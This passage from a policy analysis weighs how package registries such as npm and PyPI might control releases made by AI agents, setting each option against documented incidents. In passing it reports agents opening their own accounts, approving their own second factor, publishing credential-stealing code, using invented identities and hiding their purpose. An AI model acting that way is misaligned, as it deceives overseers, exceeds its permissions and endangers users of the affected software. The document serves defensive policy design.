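npm's rule for security tools is the nearest existing example of a compulsory label on a package registry. A program that tests whether a network can withstand an attack may look like malware to a scanner. Since July 2026, npm (2026) has required maintainers of such "dual-use" packages to declare them by adding a field to package.json and including a file named DISCLOSURE that explains the package's function and legitimate use.

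The declaration brings stricter publishing rules. A person must confirm every release with a second factor, either during the upload or by approving a staged release. The declaration doesn't guarantee publication, and npm may still scan the package further or have its staff review it. But it lets npm avoid blocking a legitimate tool by default.

npm's own instructions conflict on one point. GitHub listed trusted publishing as an acceptable method when it announced the rule, but the policy allows trusted publishing only for staging. A maintainer who relies on the announcement may find that npm rejects the next release.

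OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker will file a disclosure, so the paperwork falls on researchers and makers of defensive tools. It also criticizes npm for not publishing how it chose which maintainers to email about needing to declare. It is unclear whether the rule covers the harmless packages that researchers upload to show that a company's computers would install a stranger's code. Later versions must keep the declaration unless npm's staff approve its removal, so OpenSourceMalware's description of it as a "one-way door" is slightly too strong.

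PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* bars material for research into malware or exploits, because PyPI is mainly for installing and running code.

An agent label would be harder to enforce than npm's dual-use label. npm can find an undeclared attack tool by examining the package, and then write to the maintainer, but it can't tell from the contents of the tide-tables package whether an agent uploaded it.

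Under the dual-use rule, the declaration restricts the publisher who makes it, and that feature is worth copying. If the maintainer of tide-tables could declare the package "agent-maintained" and npm then refused direct uploads, an agent that found a forgotten token could not publish with it. But maintainers can already get this protection by blocking tokens and limiting trusted publishing to staging, so a new label would mainly make setup easier.

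### Agent accounts with a named owner

None of the four registries appears to have proposed separate rules for agents' releases. Most proposals from 2026 come from open-source projects and foundations and cover contributions to source code. A registry could still adapt some of them.

OpenSSF's draft policy lets a project permit an agent to act alone if the project limits it to specific actions, names a maintainer who answers for it, identifies its account, and lets any maintainer withdraw the permission. For publishing, this would mean an account called tide-agent that can upload only the package tide-tables and lists the maintainer as its owner. If the agent published something harmful, PyPI could block that account and contact the maintainer without interrupting their other projects.

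Registries have mostly moved away from separate machine accounts. PyPI now expects publishers to use upload tokens and organization accounts. Docker's *Service accounts* says that Docker stopped selling its enhanced service accounts in December 2024 and recommends organization access tokens. Like a machine account, a token limited to one package has an owner and is easy to cancel, but only the account shows users that an agent made the release. A registry could easily fix this by letting owners mark a token as an agent's and displaying the mark beside each release made with it.

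The burden depends on how carefully the registry checks the owner. Confirming an email address takes almost no work, but the address may not belong to a person, as Mythos 5 showed. Identity documents would be stronger evidence, but staff would have to check them, and requiring them would exclude people who publish anonymously. PyPI doesn't currently require individuals to give a real name. Operators would do most of the work, and any of them could avoid it by letting the agent use an ordinary account.

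### Compulsory labels

Some projects already require contributors to disclose AI use. OpenSSL (2026), which maintains a widely used encryption library, requires an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message when AI produced a non-trivial part of a contribution. The contributor must also sign an agreement with clauses about AI. The OpenInfra Foundation requires a similar machine-readable line.

OpenSSF moved in the opposite direction. Its first draft required contributors to disclose any use of AI, however small. The revised draft requires disclosure only when no person directed and reviewed the work, or when contributors submit AI-generated material that they haven't properly reviewed and can't fully explain. OpenSSF argues in the draft that what a reviewer has to check depends on whether anyone has read the code, not on which tool the contributor used.

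A label for releases that nobody has reviewed would suit a registry better than a label for any AI involvement. As more developers use coding agents, the broader label would appear on so many packages that users would learn little from it. The narrower one could help users decide to wait or to test a release first.

Deciding whether a label applies is harder than adding it. For example, a maintainer who skimmed 8,000 changed lines may honestly believe that they reviewed them. In the OpenSSF discussion, a commenter called arewm raised a similar concern about the sign-off line, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their work. If agents can add this line automatically, it no longer shows that a person took part.

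Publishers can leave off a label, and a registry could rarely prove that they should have used it. Honest publishers would be at a disadvantage, especially if users started avoiding labeled packages.

### Upload limits

The IndonesianFoods campaign put more than 150,000 malicious packages on npm over a couple of days in 2025, according to OpenSourceMalware. Over two days, that would be about 75,000 packages a day, more than twice the roughly 30,000 a day that people normally publish there. Nothing suggests that this was an agent's mistake, but an agent stuck in a loop could accidentally publish a large number of packages too, though fewer than this.

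npm's terms describe five million requests a month as unreasonable for any one user. Uploading 150,000 packages would stay under that number even if each upload took 30 requests. PyPI generally sets no fixed limits but can slow down or suspend an account whose use is far above normal.

A limit on how many new package names each account can create would be more precise. If each npm account could create ten a day, a flood of 150,000 packages in two days would require 7,500 accounts. Mythos 5 needed about 1,300 actions to get one account and publish from it, so the sign-up checks and the limit would reinforce each other. Most publishers would never notice the limit. Those who create many packages at once would have to ask for an exemption, and the registry would have to review their requests.

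Limiting new versions is riskier because one project may legitimately update 100 packages together, but the registry could exempt batches that a person has approved. In the Mini Shai-Hulud attack, attackers published 639 malicious versions in 22 minutes. A limit of 50 direct uploads an hour would have allowed at most 50 of them.

Limiting how many releases each publisher can make doesn't control the total number of releases if more people publish. A very low limit, such as two releases a month, would also block urgent fixes. If tide-tables 2.4.1 deletes documents and 2.4.2 fails to fix the problem, the maintainer has to be able to publish 2.4.3 that day.

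### Human approval for a new name

A registry could require a person to approve the first release under every new name. In *Enforce flags for publishing npm packages to public repositories*, a developer asks why npm lets someone publish a new package publicly without confirmation. A reply mentions an accepted proposal for a confirmation prompt. Such a prompt could keep a person from accidentally publishing a private project, but an agent can answer the prompt itself.

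A second factor is harder to get around, provided that the agent can't use it. Requiring one for new packages adds little work because most maintainers rarely create them. However, an agent that opens its own account, as Mythos 5 did, can set up the second factor itself and approve its own release. The requirement therefore protects only operators whose agents publish through the operators' accounts.

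Registry staff could give the approval instead. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day. If each review took ten minutes, the registry would need 15 to 17 people working eight hours every day of the year. A flood of uploads the size of IndonesianFoods would add 25,000 hours of work and delay honest newcomers, so the registry would also need an upload limit.

Somebody would have to pay these reviewers. A working group that includes the organizations behind PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io is already looking for sustainable funding, and OpenSSF argues that companies depending on registries must help pay for them.

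### Stricter rules for packages with wide reach

The last option is to base controls on how many systems a release could affect, regardless of who publishes it. A registry could require human approval for every release of a package above a certain number of downloads, including downloads as a dependency of other packages. npm already gives high-impact accounts extra protection, so it has some way of identifying them.

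The rule could cover few packages and still protect many users. The 1,000 highest-impact npm packages in He and colleagues' study made up less than 0.1% of all npm packages. The extra work would fall on their maintainers, many of whom are unpaid. On PyPI, the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project to get rid of its "critical" label, which suggests that a registry should offer help when it adds work.

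An attacker could avoid the rule by putting malicious code in a little-used package and waiting for it to become popular. An agent's mistake in a small package would also get through, but it would reach fewer people. People try to install some packages, such as huggingface-cli, before anyone has registered the names. A registry could cover these names by counting failed requests and requiring approval for the most requested ones.

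### The options against the documented cases

The table applies the five options to the main cases and, for comparison, to IndonesianFoods. It is based on the assumptions that the registry can't detect an undeclared agent, that new accounts can create ten names a day, and that the account holder uses a second factor to give any approval.

| Case | Agent accounts | Labels | Upload limits | Approval for new names | Rules by reach |
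|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's package | Missed: it opened an ordinary account | Missed: scanners install labeled packages too | Missed: it uploaded one package | Missed: it presumably controlled the second factor | Missed: the package had no users |
| react-codeshift | Missed: the agent uploaded nothing | Missed: the error was in a skill on GitHub | Missed: an attacker needs only one name | Missed: an attacker would approve their own package | Missed: the name had no downloads yet |
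| Claude Code settings files | Missed: the archive would be the same | Missed: a label doesn't remove a password | Missed: the leaks came from ordinary uploads | Mostly missed: the approver would have to notice the file | Mostly missed: the approver would have to notice the file |
| PromptMink commit | Missed: the owner's name doesn't reveal a bad dependency | Missed: the commit already named Claude | Missed: it added one dependency | Missed: the dependency looked harmless | Missed: the dependency looked harmless |
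| Cline 2.3.0 | Missed: someone used the project's own token | Missed: a thief would leave the label off | Missed: it was one release | Missed: the name already existed | Stopped, if Cline was above the threshold: a token alone could not have published it |
| UK AI Security Institute test | Missed: the agent used invented identities | Missed: the agent hid its purpose | Missed: it made one main contribution | Missed: the project already existed | Missed: no release took place |
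| IndonesianFoods | Missed: ordinary accounts would still work | Missed: the publishers would leave the label off | Delayed: the flood would need thousands of accounts | Delayed: the publishers would have to approve the packages | Missed: the packages were new |

Of the 35 entries, one is a stop and two are delays. Separate accounts and labels, the two options that apply only to agents, would not have stopped or delayed any of the cases. One reason is that an agent clearly uploaded a package on its own only in the first case. In the others, the agent's mistake happened before publication, or a person may have uploaded the package.

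Approval by registry staff would have worked better in the first case. A reviewer who opened Mythos 5's package might have found the code that sent out credentials, and the review would at least have delayed the package's release.

The main benefit of an account with a named owner is that someone can respond quickly to a bad release, but the table doesn't measure response time. It also leaves out ordinary faults, such as a wrong tide calculation released by an agent using its operator's token. These faults may be common, but they rarely lead to a public investigation. When such a fault occurs, a visible agent account could help the registry find the right person and help users recognize the agent's other releases.

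The choice among the options is therefore partly a matter of judgment. The strongest case for compulsory rules is for those based on how widely a package is used, because they limit the worst outcomes and don't require the registry to identify agents. A limit on new package names also seems worthwhile, since it would affect few honest publishers. Marked tokens or agent accounts are worth offering as an option, but a compulsory agent label would add work and couldn't be reliably checked. Separate rules for agents would be easier to justify if their releases proved to contain far more serious faults than people's releases of similar packages, or if registries could verify which agent had made an upload.
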